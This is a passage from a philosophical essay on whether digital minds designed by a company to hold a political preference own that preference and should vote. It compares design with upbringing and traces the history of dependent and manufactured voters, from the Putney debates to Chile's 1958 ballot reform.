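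If Pereboom is right, the million human voters in the example are no more responsible for their choices than she is, so his conclusion would not count against her in particular. It would also mean that democracy has always worked without the kind of freedom that such responsibility requires.

### Whether there was anyone to manipulate

Mele hesitates to call the zygote story a case of manipulation. In a remark that Kearns quotes, he says that, strictly speaking, you can manipulate a human being only if that human being already exists. Diana did not override Ernie's wishes, because he had none when she created the zygote. Kearns sees no problem with the idea of manipulating someone before they exist, and thinks it makes no substantive difference whether we call it manipulation, programming or design.

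The reply does identify a difference between Nora and Beth, since the dean took away Beth's earlier character. Nobody took a preference away from Nora, but that doesn't establish that the one she has is hers. On Bales's reading, Mele allows that makers compel a being they create when they implant a desire that it is practically unable to shed. People may be born with a few such desires, perhaps for food and warmth, but they also have many that they can shed or that develop later in legitimate ways.

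The reply also assumes that the designer finishes shaping the mind before it exists. Bradley and Saad think this is unrealistic for a mind like Emma. Her company can't write her values in at the outset, so it has to cultivate them through long training, during which it erases thoughts it dislikes and tests her again. Bradley and Saad call this brainwashing. Today's language models get their leanings in stages, and a digital mind produced similarly might come into existence partway through. If Nora was already someone when the company adjusted her view of the tax, her case is the same as Beth's. A company that relied on this reply would need to know when in training its minds began, and nobody knows how to establish that.

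### Minds made to serve

The fullest discussion of designed desires concerns servants. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) defends building artificial persons designed to want to do work that people find unpleasant. He excludes slavery, which he takes to involve work against one's will, and altering the desires of someone who already exists. His example is a robot that loves clean laundry. That seems an arbitrary thing to live for to human beings, but he points out that their taste for tea is arbitrary too.

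Petersen offers followers of Kant a dilemma. If the laundry robot can be autonomous, we respect it by letting it pursue its ends, which include laundry. If it can't, we can't wrong it, just as we can't wrong a washing machine. He thinks a better objection is that the robot's life is poorer than one with friendship and philosophy. But a philosopher robot would have been a different individual, so the maker has not deprived the laundry robot of a better life it could have had.

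Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza reject this defence. They require that an AI with human-like moral status appreciate its own worth and have time to explore and perhaps change its values. In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) develops the first requirement through Klara, the artificial companion in a Kazuo Ishiguro novel. Klara wants only the good of the child she serves, and would gladly die to improve that child's life a little. Schwitzgebel calls creating such a being an atrocity, however happy she is, because her makers gave her the intelligence of an equal but not the capacity to value herself as an equal.

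The second requirement concerns how the mind came to have the preference. Petersen compares a robot dishwasher to a person who decides that washing dishes is a decent way to earn a living. Schwitzgebel answers that the person had, or should have had, a long childhood in which to try out other values and reject those of their parents. Bradley and Saad discuss a harder example from Schwitzgebel and Garza, a conscious probe created with a longing to dive into the sun for science. It knows that its makers gave it this longing and is delighted to have it. But the probe never had a chance to want anything else, even though its mission may be worthwhile.

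Bales argues that willing servitude impairs autonomy even when the servants are happy, free to leave and never required to do wrong. One of his reasons is that a servant who wants to vacuum because somebody wants a clean floor has only derivative desires, and such a person hardly governs herself. His other reason is that if people have their desires because those desires serve their creator's interests, their autonomy suffers whatever the desires are for. He answers the objection that a servant is no worse off than if it had never existed by arguing that an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off. For example, a husband who secretly changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier wrongs her, even though he may do her no harm.

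Not all of this carries over to voting. Nora wants cheap computing whether or not the company still does, so her desire is not derivative. It also shows no lack of self-respect, since the tax falls on something she needs. The servitude arguments would apply fully to two other kinds of voter. One has only the political wish that the company get its way, whatever that turns out to be. The other, which is close to Klara except that it can vote, votes against every law that would protect it from its maker.

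Bales's argument from origin applies to Nora, because the company gave her the preference for its own benefit, but how much follows from this is less clear. Bales is mainly concerned with beings whose only desire is to serve, and Nora may have opinions on schools, music and foreign policy that the company never considered. She may be largely autonomous as a person, but the preference she votes on is what matters in an election. Someone can govern herself in most things and still have one conviction that belongs more to its designer than to her. If that is true of Nora, her vote on the computing tax would be suspect, but not her vote on schools.

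Bales also limits his question to whether we may create willing servants, and leaves aside how we should treat those who already exist. If making Nora was wrong, the company wronged her, but whether her vote should count is a separate question.

### Whether the power to revise settles it

Several of these writers care whether the mind can change its preferences. Mele asks whether it can shed the desire, and Schwitzgebel and Garza ask whether it has had a fair chance to reconsider. An attractive compromise would be that a designed preference becomes the mind's own once the mind has had a real opportunity to reject it and has kept it.

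However, a designer can also set the standards by which a mind revises its opinions. Suppose Nora starts out 99 per cent confident that the tax on computing should fall, which is odds of 99 to 1. She then meets independent pieces of evidence against the cut, each of which ought to halve her odds. After six pieces the odds are still about 1.5 to 1 in favour. The seventh takes them below even, and she changes her mind. Now suppose the company has also taught her to be suspicious of arguments for taxing computing, so that each piece divides her odds by only 1.1. She will need 49 pieces. In both cases Nora can revise her view and would truthfully say that she has an open mind. But in the second she may vote all her life without meeting enough evidence to change her view.

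A stricter rule would require her to choose her standards too. But she would have to choose them by some further standard, which she would also have to choose, and so on without end. Mickelson, who has reworked the zygote argument, thinks Ernie's problem is that he did not create himself in the way freedom requires, not that determinism is true. She takes the story to show that free will is impossible. If owning a preference required standards that owed nothing to anyone else, no voter, human or digital, would own one.

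A weaker requirement seems more reasonable, namely that nobody should have tuned the standards to protect the preference. With digital minds there may even be ways to check. One could make a copy of Nora that starts with the opposite view of the tax, and give both the same evidence. If each still holds her original opinion years later, their power to revise is not doing much. If they come to agree, the starting point at least has not decided the outcome, although a company could have rigged the standards so that everyone ends up favouring the cut. To look for that, one could give Nora an equally strong set of arguments about a tax in which the company has no stake, and see whether she weighs them in the same way. (Making a person in order to test her raises moral problems of its own, and Bradley and Saad count the creation of an Emma for such a purpose as a wrong.)

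These checks could more easily expose a rigged mind than clear an honest one, because a voter who needs cheap computing might keep her opinion under fair standards too.

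## How does design differ from upbringing and schooling?

Human voters did not choose the origins of their politics either. One man in the example votes against the tax cut because his parents were trade unionists, and his neighbour votes for it because she grew up among people who distrusted the state. Officials count both ballots without asking where the opinions came from. According to the parity objection, they should count Nora's ballot the same way, because if an unchosen origin disqualified her, it would disqualify everyone.

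This is a good answer to anyone who objects only that Nora did not choose her starting point, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks design differs from upbringing in a way that matters. To assess that claim, we need to know how people form their political views and how much control anyone has over the process.

### What parents pass on

In the spring of 1965, researchers at the University of Michigan interviewed 1,669 students in their last year at American secondary schools, and at least one parent of 94 per cent of them. Jennings and Niemi (1966), in *Family Structure and the Transmission of Political Values*, compared the answers within families and found that 59 per cent of the students belonged to the same broad group as their parent (Democrat, Republican or independent), while about 7 per cent belonged to the party opposing their parent's. If students and parents had been paired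 at random, about 35 per cent would have matched.

Parents and children agreed less about particular issues than about party loyalty. On a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, the association between their views was 0.47 for party loyalty, 0.34 for the federal government's role in integrating schools and 0.29 for school prayer. It was only 0.05 for whether someone should be free to make a speech against religion. Even the higher figures may overstate what parents pass on because, as Jennings and Niemi point out, something else may have influenced both parent and child.

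In *The Transmission of Political Values from Parent to Child* (1968), Jennings and Niemi found that families that talked a lot about politics were no better at passing on their views, and that closeness and parental control made little difference. They called these patterns perplexing. But with data from three generations, Jennings, Laura Stoker and Jake Bowers reported in *Politics across Generations* (2009) that parents pass on their views more successfully if the family is very political and the parents give consistent cues over time.

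### What twins add

Alford, Funk and Hibbing (2005), in *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?*, offered another explanation of the perplexing patterns, which is that much of the resemblance between parents and children is genetic. They used a large survey of American twins, who had said whether they agreed with 28 items such as "death penalty" and "property tax". Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Let h² be the share of the variation in an attitude that comes from genetic differences, and c² the share that comes from surroundings both twins have in common, such as their home. If the two simply add up, the correlations between twins should be

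r(identical) = h² + c²

r(fraternal) = ½h² + c²

and subtracting one from the other gives h² = 2 × [r(identical) − r(fraternal)]. The rest of the variation comes from chance and from experiences that only one twin had.

Averaged over the 28 items, genes accounted for 32 per cent of the variation and the shared environment for 16 per cent. For the property tax, the item closest to Nora's opinion, the figures were 41 and 6 per cent. For party affiliation, they were 14 and 41 per cent. These percentages describe differences within a population, so we can't infer from them how much of one person's opinion is genetic. They also vary from place to place. The genetic share for attitudes to immigration was 32 per cent in the American data, but only 7 per cent in an Australian survey that asked about non-white immigration.

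Critics say the method is biased towards finding genetic influence. It assumes that the surroundings of identical twins are no more alike, in ways that affect their politics, than those of fraternal twins. If being treated more alike adds d to the correlation between identical twins, the formula overstates the genetic share by 2d and understates the environmental share by d. If d were 0.05, the true genetic average would be 22 per cent instead of 32, and if d were 0.16, it would be zero.

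Alford and colleagues reply that identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins even when their parents were wrong about which kind they were, and that studies of twins raised apart give similar results. Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012) tested purely environmental explanations of twins' political similarity on new data and found little support for them. This was not an independent check, since Alford and both of his 2005 co-authors took part. Adoption studies do not rely on the disputed assumption about twins' environments. Emily Willoughby and colleagues (2021) studied 394 adoptive and biological families with children over 30 and found that, for most of the political attitudes measured, parents influenced their children through both genes and upbringing.

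The parity objection holds whichever side of this dispute is right, because a voter chooses neither her genes nor her parents. But the same figures show that nobody else had much control over her politics either. Parents cannot choose which of their genes a child receives. The shared environment includes the neighbourhood and often the school as well as the home, so what parents deliberately teach can account for only part of its share, which is often small already.

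Suppose the 50,000 extra voters were the grown-up children of parents who all favoured the tax cut, instead of digital minds. Suppose these parents passed on their views as successfully as the Democrats of 1965, 65.9 per cent of whose children were Democrats and 7.3 per cent Republicans. About 32,950 of the children would then vote for the cut and 3,650 against it, if the undecided did not vote. The cut would fail by 523,650 votes to 512,950, whereas it passed with the company's 50,000 designed voters. Even this comparison overstates the parents' influence, since families pass on opinions about particular policies less reliably than party loyalty.

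Upbringing can be more powerful than these correlations suggest, at least when an institution teaches everyone the same thing. Twin studies explain why people differ, so they would hardly detect the effect if every school in a country taught that private property was sacred. In the 1960s Robert Hess and Judith Torney judged the public school to be the most important means of political socialisation in the United States. Jennings and Niemi remarked that, if so, education might be the main instrument for manipulating new generations. The influence of Nora's company would be invisible in the same way, because a study of its 50,000 voters would find no variation in their views on the tax.

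### Habermas on answering back

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thinks design differs from upbringing in principle. In *The Future of Human Nature* (English translation 2003), he considers parents who could choose their children's genetic traits. He would allow them to prevent serious disease, because they can assume the child would consent, but he objects to their choosing talents or inclinations according to their own preferences.

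His argument starts from an ordinary upbringing. Parents who want a musician press a daughter to practise, but they do it by talking to her, and she can refuse, bargain or ask why. A small child can't do this very well, but when she is older she can reconsider what her parents wanted, reject their reasons and free herself from at least some of the effects. If her parents had instead altered her genes to serve that wish, they would have acted before she could say anything. She might resent the alteration or come to accept it, but they never discussed it with her when her answer could have made a difference.

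Habermas fears that the daughter may be unable to see herself as the sole author of her life, since her parents have made themselves co-authors. He also fears that the two generations would no longer stand as equals, because the parents made a decision about her that she could never make about them. An inborn talent that nobody chose creates neither problem, however strongly it shapes her life. If he is right, the parity objection fails, because it treats genes that nobody chose and a preference that a company chose as the same kind of origin, one the voter did not choose.

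One reply is that genes do not settle what people do. A girl with engineered musical gifts can still give up music, and Alford and colleagues likewise stress that people can act against their genetic predispositions. This reply works better for human children than for Nora, because her company gave her an opinion about a tax directly, rather than a temperament that might or might not lead to one.

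Critics can also say that Habermas overstates how easily people can revise what their upbringing taught them. A boy who learned to fear hell at four may never lose that fear, even if he rejects the doctrine by forty. Habermas holds that reflection, or therapy if necessary, can weaken such attitudes, and sometimes it can. But then the question is how easily a particular person can revise a particular attitude, and some designed minds might do so more easily than the boy. Nora could dispute the company's reasons in public and campaign against it, and its files would give her a fuller record of its intentions than most children have of their parents'.

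Habermas's argument about equality seems even weaker. No child decides how its parents are made, yet parents and their grown children are equal citizens. Habermas also has to claim that being designed by someone else would damage a person's standing or self-understanding. It might, but that would depend heavily on how other people treated her. If they looked down on Nora as a product, denying her a vote on that ground would make the inequality worse.

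The remaining difference is timing. A father who lectures his daughter about taxes can see her roll her eyes, and may change his mind or at least his methods, so her reactions help form her. If a company sets a mind's preference before the mind exists, the mind cannot react while the preference is being set, and an argument ten years later cannot make up for that. This difference does not apply to a mind that came into existence partway through its training and was free to react to the rest.

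### No default and no deeper self

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, ask whether people may engineer digital minds that reliably support certain rights and privileges of existing humans. They test the idea by imagining the same being done to human children. Cultures routinely teach children to respect their parents and institutions, but a plan to instil such attitudes by altering sperm and eggs would be more controversial. They mention the worry that it would bypass the child's own mind and volition. They do not claim to settle the matter, but they point out two ways in which digital minds may differ from children.

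They first argue that there may be no default for the creator to leave alone. Human parents can conceive a child without engineering it, but programmers have to choose a training objective and data, so they might as well choose the ones with better consequences. This is a serious problem for Habermas, whose argument relies on a natural beginning that nobody controls. If no digital mind could have such a beginning, he would have to say that all of them lack equal standing, including those whose makers took every care to leave them free.

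But a designer who has to make some choice about a digital mind's politics does not have to make the one that serves the designer's interests. Nora's company had to train her on something, but it did not have to check what she thought about the computing tax and keep adjusting her until she opposed it. It could have chosen sources without regard to their view of the tax, drawn her starting opinion at random, or let an outside body choose. Similarly, a child has to learn some version of history, but few people think this entitles parents to teach whatever version suits the family business. The lack of a default excuses a designer for having influence, but not for using it to win a vote. And some digital minds would have a default, since engineers who made one by copying a human brain could leave the original person's politics unchanged.

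Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that an engineered preference may conflict with other inclinations. A child engineered to please her parents, for example, might end up consumed by guilt or with part of herself thwarted. Engineers might avoid this in a digital mind by making it more unified, or by adding the preference with such a "light touch" that it caused no inner strife and did not interfere with the mind's other activities.

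This is a persuasive answer to worries about the mind's welfare, but it may make things worse for independence of will. Inclinations that don't fit an upbringing can help people break with it. A bookish boy in a family that despises books has an inclination his parents did not give him, and it may eventually lead him to leave home. If Nora has no such inclinations, she won't suffer from a divided mind, but she will also have one less source of resistance. Her opinion about the tax would also easily pass the light-touch test, even though it decides the referendum, because it is a single view that leaves her free to get on with her life.

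Real designers also might not achieve such unity. Digital minds made by a process like the one that produces today's language models might well retain other leanings beneath the ones their makers wanted. These leanings would give them less peace of mind, but would also make them more likely to disagree with the company.

### Parents, schools, sects and designers

Nora's company looks very unlike loving parents, so it may be fairer to compare it with harsher human upbringings. A closed religious sect, which keeps its children away from outsiders and punishes doubt, can leave them with very few alternatives. Democracies still let those children vote when they grow up.

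| Who shapes the voter | Precision | Competing influences | Chance to answer back | Reversibility | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Moderate on party, low on most policies | Many | From early childhood | Often possible through later experience | A few children |
| State school | Uncertain, perhaps high on shared assumptions | Family, friends and media | In class and afterwards | Often possible through later experience | A whole generation |
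| Closed sect | Probably higher than for most parents | Few, but inborn temperament remains | Costly | Possible, often only by leaving | The sect's own children |
| Designer | Potentially very high | As few as the designer allows | None before the mind exists | Easy in principle for whoever can edit the mind | As many minds as hardware allows |

Precision and reversibility are both matters of degree. Parents try to shape a child's politics and often miss, while a designer might rarely miss, though the people who train today's models aren't yet that accurate. On reversibility, a digital mind might even be better off than a human. If Nora came to hate her opinion about the tax, an engineer might be able to remove it in an afternoon, which nobody can do for the man who still fears hell. But that engineer could also put the opinion back, so the mind could escape its preference more easily but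 would be less independent from control. In the example, nobody can edit Nora, and she has to change her mind by thinking, as people do.

Designed minds and children differ by degree in how many competing influences they have, unless the designer removes all such influences. Even the strictest sect does not choose its children's temperaments, and some of those children are stubborn or curious. A designer could in principle choose everything that corresponds to genes, home and school, as well as the standards by which the mind judges all three. The mind could then resist its designer only with resources the designer had chosen. That would be a difference in kind, as would having no chance at all to respond while the preference forms. A designed mind need not differ in either way. A company that trained Nora on varied material and fixed only her view of the tax would have left her with more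 independent resources than many children raised in sects have.

The difference in scale is one of degree, since each part of it has a human precedent. Parents decide to create voters, although they create few and can't count on their loyalty. A ministry of education can shape millions of people, but it did not bring them into existence. A sect that encourages large families does some of both, but it has to wait about eighteen years for each new voter, and some of the children leave. A designer could decide how many voters there will be and what they will think, and as Shulman and Bostrom point out, software can be copied almost at once. No human institution has combined these powers to anything like that extent. The combination threatens the other voters in the referendum, but it has little bearing on whether any one of the 50,000 thinks for herself. Considered on her own, Nora may be no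 less independent than a woman who votes as her sect taught her.

Democracies may ignore the origins of voters' opinions to prevent abuse, though the parity objection also assumes they do so because origins don't matter. If officials could strike voters off for absorbing their politics uncritically, they would soon use that power against their opponents. In Nora's case, the company's files might prove where her opinion came from, which would make it harder for officials to invent a case against her. But they would still have to decide which origins were bad enough to disqualify a voter, and the party in power would have an interest in that decision.

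## How have democracies treated dependent voters and manufactured votes?

For centuries, many lawmakers concluded that a man who depended on someone else should not vote, because the other man would control his vote. This argument is closer to the objection against Nora than any other in the history of voting rights.

### Servants, tenants and tutors

In autumn 1647, after Parliament had defeated Charles I in the first English civil war, members of its army met at Putney, near London, to debate a draft constitution. York University's *Extract from the debates at the General Council of the Army, Putney* records the debate of 29 October. Maximilian Petty, who spoke for the reformers, wanted an equal voice for all inhabitants who had not lost their birthright. Henry Ireton, a senior officer, replied that only people with a permanent stake in the kingdom should vote, such as those who owned land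 or had trading rights in a town. He feared that people without such a stake would give their liberty away, and wanted voters to be "men freed from dependence upon others".

Petty agreed with part of this. He would exclude servants, apprentices and people who lived on alms, because they "depend upon the will of other men" and would be afraid to displease them. He added a separate reason for servants and apprentices, that they "are included in their masters". By this argument, even a servant who dared to vote on his own opinions would supposedly need no vote, because his master already spoke for him. The exclusion applied only while a man was in that position, and Oliver Cromwell described it as covering "Servants, while servants". According to Spartacus Educational's *Putney Debates*, the two sides eventually agreed on votes for all men except servants and alms-takers.

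Colonel Thomas Rainborough, by contrast, saw dependence as a reason to give people the vote. He had known rich men to turn the poor out of their homes, and he thought that people with no say in the laws would stay at the mercy of such men.

The jurist William Blackstone made the classic version of this argument in *Blackstone on the Constitution* (an extract from his eighteenth-century *Commentaries on the Laws of England*). He wrote that the purpose of a property qualification was to exclude people in so low a position that others assumed they had "no will of their own". If they could vote, they would be tempted to let someone else dispose of their votes, giving a rich or cunning man a larger share in elections than was consistent with general liberty. Blackstone conceded that if everyone were likely to vote freely, everyone should have a vote, however poor. He excluded dependent people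 to keep the remaining voters on an equal footing. He was less troubled that a man with land in several places could vote in each.

Blackstone was describing control over voters when he wrote of people with "no will of their own", although the phrase suggests that their wills were not independent. A labourer who votes as his landlord wishes may know what he wants but be too frightened or too poor to vote for it.

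In the 1790s the philosopher Immanuel Kant distinguished active citizens, who take part in making the law, from passive citizens, whom the law protects but who have no vote. He classed private tutors, barbers and all women as passive, but schoolteachers and wig-makers as active. Davies (2023), in *Kant on Civil Self-Sufficiency*, argues that these seemingly arbitrary classifications depend on authority, not poverty. On this reading, passive citizens can survive only by taking orders from a private person. Civil servants also take orders, but they count as active because the orders come from the state, which Kant thought expressed the general will.

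Kant never explained why people under private authority should not vote, so Davies reconstructs the possible reasons and finds none of them sufficient. One is that such people cannot form their own judgements, but a tutor may know more than the head of the household, and a travelling blacksmith cannot obey all his customers if they disagree. If Kant was worried about pressure from employers, he could have recommended a secret ballot. Davies thinks it more likely that Kant feared corruption, in which dependants vote for a private interest instead of the public interest. That fear would not justify a general ban either, because the head of a company is as likely as her employees to vote for the company's interests. Davies suggests that, at most, it might justify excluding dependants from decisions in which their employer has a stake.

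Kant's test would give strange results for digital minds. If Nora could stay in existence only by working under a company's orders, she would be a passive citizen. Davies points out that, on Kant's principle, a state could create active citizens by nationalising private firms. Nora would presumably become an active citizen if the government took over her employer, even though she would still hold every opinion her designer gave her.

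### Wives as second votes

Opponents of women's suffrage extended the argument to marriage. The Oregon Secretary of State traces many anti-suffrage ideas to coverture, the English legal doctrine, adopted by American states, that husband and wife were one person in law. An American pamphlet reproduced in Feministing's *Vintage Sexism* (2013) urged men to vote no, partly on the grounds that 80 per cent of the women who would gain the vote were married and could only "double or annul" their husbands' votes.

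The word "annul" undermines the argument, since a wife who can annul her husband's vote has a will of her own. The suffragist Alice Duer Miller mocked this sort of reasoning in a list of reasons against votes for women, which Poetry Out Loud reprints. Two of the reasons are that every woman will vote as her husband tells her to and that women will form a solid party and outvote men.

But doubling married men's votes could change a result. Suppose 600 married men split 330 to 270 in favour of a proposal, and 300 single men split 200 to 100 against it. The proposal fails by 470 votes to 430. If the 600 wives then get the vote and all copy their husbands, it passes by 760 to 740. Married voters still split in the same proportion, but they now make up a larger share of the electorate.

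None of this shows that wives who agreed with their husbands were obeying them. A couple might agree because they shared an income and a church, or because the wife had persuaded her husband. Where wives did obey, the law was a large part of the reason, because coverture had put a married woman's property largely under her husband's control. Legislators who cited this dependence as a reason to deny her the vote could have reduced it by changing the law.

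### Hiding the vote

The economist David Ricardo described dependent voters much as Blackstone had, but he wanted to let them keep the vote and stop their landlords from seeing it. In an 1824 defence of the secret ballot, quoted in *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson 2006), he wrote that it was a cruel mockery to tell a man he could choose between A and B if voting for B would ruin him, because the vote really belonged to his landlord.

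British voters still declared their choices in public in 1841, when Lord Stanley observed that people forecast county elections by counting the great landowners and the occupiers under them. The Ballot Act, which received royal assent on 18 July 1872, replaced public voting with paper ballots (History Today, *Voting Before the Secret Ballot*). Rix (2013), in *‘Watched with considerable curiosity’*, describes the first parliamentary election under the Act, at Pontefract in Yorkshire that August. Each voter marked a paper in private, folded it and put it in a closed box. The ballots carried numbers, so officials could still trace a vote if someone challenged the election (Irish Legal News, *Irish Legal Heritage*).

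The British results were mixed. PoliticsHome reports that at the general election of 1874, voters in many Irish constituencies defied powerful landowners. The Act may not fully explain this, because supporters of Irish Home Rule had already won several seats under open voting. Commissioners reported in 1880 that the ballot had not had "the slightest effect in checking bribery", since many voters now took money from both sides. Their one hope was that a briber could no longer check what he had paid for. The journalist Paul Foot, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *1872 Reform Act (Secret Ballot)*, claimed that blatant bribery vanished at once, which is hard to reconcile with the commissioners' findings. He also thought that landlords and employers went on influencing elections more discreetly. Secrecy did not make elections peaceful either. History of Parliament's *The Secret Ballot* (2022)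 found no newspaper reports of violence in Pontefract's ten general elections from 1832 to 1868, but did find them for the next five.

Better evidence comes from Chile. Before 1958, each party printed its own ballot papers, so anyone who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for the Socialist paper. On the large estates, many workers were *inquilinos*, permanent labourers who lived on the landlord's property. A law of May 1958 introduced a single official ballot that listed every party.

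Baland and Robinson explain why landlords could control votes so cheaply. A landlord can't watch his workers all day, so he makes the job good enough that they will work hard to keep it. Suppose the job is worth 100 pesos a month to a worker who could get only 70 elsewhere. Dismissal would cost him 30 pesos a month, and the landlord can use that threat to control his vote as well as his work, at little extra cost. A party that approached an independent farmer would have to compensate him fully for voting against his own views, so it was cheaper for parties to buy votes in bulk from landlords. On this account, the *inquilinos* were vulnerable because they were better off than the migrant labourers they would have had to join if dismissed.

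The two economists compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 municipalities. The right-wing parties, which the landowners traditionally supported, lost 16.2 percentage points where there were relatively few *inquilinos* and 30.3 points where there were relatively many. In 1957, the right's vote share was about 6 points higher for each increase of 14 percentage points in the ratio of *inquilinos* to voters, but by 1965 that advantage had disappeared.

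Some of the change may have come from the rise of the Christian Democrats, who were gaining ground across Chile in these years and appealed strongly to rural voters. Some estate workers may have changed their minds, not merely lost their fear. The estimates also become weaker, and some lose statistical significance, when Baland and Robinson allow each province its own trend. But a later study of theirs supports the same conclusion. Bellemare, in *Land and Politics*, quotes its finding that the 1958 reform lowered land prices by about 26 per cent where *inquilinos* predominated, which suggests that buyers had been paying for the workers' votes as well as the land.

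### Mill's case for voting in public

John Stuart Mill opposed the secret ballot. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argued that a vote is a trust, not a possession that voters may use as they like. In his view, voters exercise power over other people, including those who have no vote, and so owe them an honest judgement of the common good. Those people have an interest in seeing how voters use that power, and secrecy makes it easier to vote for personal profit or out of spite.

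Mill supported public voting but made an exception for societies in which powerful men could coerce voters. He thought Britain had been one of them thirty years earlier, but that by 1861 voters' selfishness had become a greater danger than bullying by landlords. He may have been too optimistic about the landlords, and no one has found a way to make votes public while hiding them from voters' employers.

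His argument still identifies a drawback of secrecy. If Nora had to vote in public, her fellow citizens could ask her why she wanted the tax cut and whether it would help anyone besides digital minds and the company. They might learn that she had good reasons. But open voting would also show the company which of its designs had voted as it intended, and it could use that information if it planned to make more digital minds.

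### Voters made out of land

The dependent voters at Putney and in Chile already existed, and powerful people controlled them. Other powerful people added new voters to the register. For centuries a man could vote in an English county if he owned a freehold (land held outright or for life) worth 40 shillings (£2) a year. A landowner with an estate worth £100 a year could therefore divide it on paper among fifty trusted men, who became freeholders, voted as he asked, and gave the land back afterwards under a private agreement. Contemporaries called these faggot votes.

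Parliament first tried to cancel the transfers with an Act of 1696, which voided any conveyance of land made to multiply votes. A second Act, in 1711, instead treated a sham transfer as a real one. The landowner could not enforce the secret promise to return the land, so he risked losing it to a nominal owner who could vote as he pleased. Anyone who took part also risked a fine of £40.

The practice survived anyway, partly because a patron could usually find men who wouldn't betray him. National totals are hard to establish because the register didn't distinguish faggot voters from other freeholders. But these votes could matter because some electorates were tiny. W. E. Gladstone denounced his opponents' faggot votes when he campaigned for the Scottish county of Midlothian in 1879 and 1880, and he won the seat by only 1,579 votes to 1,368. The reform act of 1884 ended the main methods of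 creating such votes. It denied the vote to most people whose only property was a payment charged on someone else's land, and in most cases it let only one of several joint owners register.

In the 1840s, the Anti-Corn Law League, which opposed tariffs on imported grain, ran a similar campaign with real purchases. It urged its supporters to buy 40-shilling freeholds in counties where their votes might tip the result. The buyers paid for the land, kept it and voted for free trade because they believed in it. Landowners complained that this was the old trick again, but the courts accepted such votes if the purchase was genuine, even when its purpose was political. The League had manufactured a constituency, but the votes were lawful because each voter owned his land and held his own opinion.

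### Citizens made before an election

In New York, party organisers produced voters by naturalising immigrants. Most immigrants could apply for citizenship after five years in the United States, and a witness had to swear to their residence and good character. In the weeks before the presidential election of November 1868, Tammany Hall, the Democratic organisation that dominated the city, sent thousands of applicants to friendly judges, printing the forms and paying the fees. A committee of the House of Representatives reported in 1869 that some witnesses had vouched for large numbers of strangers, and that courts had issued citizenship certificates to people who never appeared in court. The committee's Democratic members disputed the Republican majority's conclusions.

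New York City's courts naturalised roughly 41,000 people in 1868, compared with an average of about 9,000 a year over the previous decade. The Democratic candidate, Horatio Seymour, carried New York State by 10,000 votes but lost the presidency to Ulysses S. Grant. The roughly 32,000 extra new citizens were more than three times Seymour's margin, but this doesn't prove that fraud won him the state. Naturalisations normally rose before a presidential election, many applicants were fully qualified, and not all of them voted, or voted Democratic.

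Congress responded in July 1870 by making naturalisation fraud a federal crime and allowing federal courts to appoint observers to watch registration and voting in cities of more than 20,000 people. These measures dealt with false papers and false witnesses, but they did nothing about a labourer who had lived in the city for seven years, wanted to vote Democratic and became a citizen that October because Tammany paid his fee. He was entitled to vote, even though the party had brought him into the electorate for its own purposes.

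### What secrecy leaves in place

The tax cut would still pass even if all 50,000 digital minds voted in perfect secrecy. Baland and Robinson's model shows why the Chilean remedy, the secret ballot, would fail here. They assume that each worker already prefers one party and that the landlord makes him vote against it. If the landlord can't see the ballot, the worker votes for the party he prefers. Nora would also vote according to her own preference in secret, but the company chose that preference.

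The measures against manufactured votes would not help either. The Act of 1711 worked by freeing the nominal voter from his patron, but Nora's company has already given up all control over her. Election observers could confirm that the 50,000 are distinct individuals with a legal right to vote, but this example already assumes that.

Irish courts came closer to the problem in 1892, when they overturned both elections in County Meath. A Catholic bishop had declared in a pastoral letter that nobody could support the followers of Charles Stewart Parnell and remain a Catholic, and Parnell's opponents had won both seats. The ballot had been secret for twenty years, so no priest could see how anyone voted, but a believer who feared for his soul would not have felt safe even in a polling booth. The threat worked only because of beliefs he had learned long before the election. The judges ruled against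 the clergy's pressure but did not ask whether a Catholic upbringing had made the voters' opinions someone else's. Parnell's opponents won both seats again in the new elections that the judges ordered.

Blackstone wanted to exclude dependent voters so that one powerful man would not have a larger share in elections than other people, a danger Rousseau also saw in factions. The company has gained such a share. But Blackstone's test was whether a voter was under somebody's "immediate dominion", and nobody has dominion over Nora, so the test would not exclude her. A rule that covered the company would have to consider how many voters it had made and what it had made them want. Investigating whom those voters now fear would reveal neither.

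## What happens to an election when one creator makes many voters?

The law professor Ryan Calo posed this problem as a thought experiment in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Calo 2015). An artificial intelligence announces that it is self-aware, and nobody can prove it wrong. It has read a 1942 case in which the US Supreme Court called procreation one of the basic civil rights, so it claims a right to copy itself, its only way to reproduce. The copies want to count towards representation in Congress and, eventually, to vote. Calo calls this the "Copy or Vote Paradox". Each right looks fundamental, but a being that can copy itself indefinitely would overwhelm the system of government if it had both. Calo asks which right we should take away but doesn't answer.

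Calo doubted that machines would think like people in the foreseeable future. He used the case to complain that scholars who write about conscious machines pick one manageable question, such as whether we may switch them off, and ignore the rest. In his *Keynote Address* to a 2018 law symposium, he supposed that the machine could also reproduce by combining with another algorithm, and worried that it could "vote early and vote often".

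Calo's machine seems to want descendants and gains extra votes as a side effect, but in other versions the copies are made for their votes. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change to keep whoever could afford the most "voting-clones" from winning elections. Schwitzgebel, in *New in Draft*, imagines a wealthy robot, Robo-Elon, who makes a million duplicates of himself just in time to register for the November elections. Robo-Elon could also make them the day before a census. A limit on copying might only slow this down, because if every AI person could split once a year, the AI population could still grow a thousandfold in a decade.

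The voters need not be copies of anyone. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) consider minds that someone mass-produces to "reliably support any cause". Nora and the other 49,999 digital voters fit this description, at least on the computing tax. Once such minds can be made, Bostrom and Shulman argue, a democracy must either modify the rule of one person, one vote or regulate their creation.

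### Changing who counts

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) shows how manufactured voters resemble older ways of fixing a result. Baum mainly discusses the proposal that AI systems should follow society's combined values, but he treats elections as the same kind of procedure. Any such procedure involves deciding whose values count (standing), how to identify those values (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). People can bias all three. For example, loaded questions distort measurement, and gerrymandering distorts aggregation.

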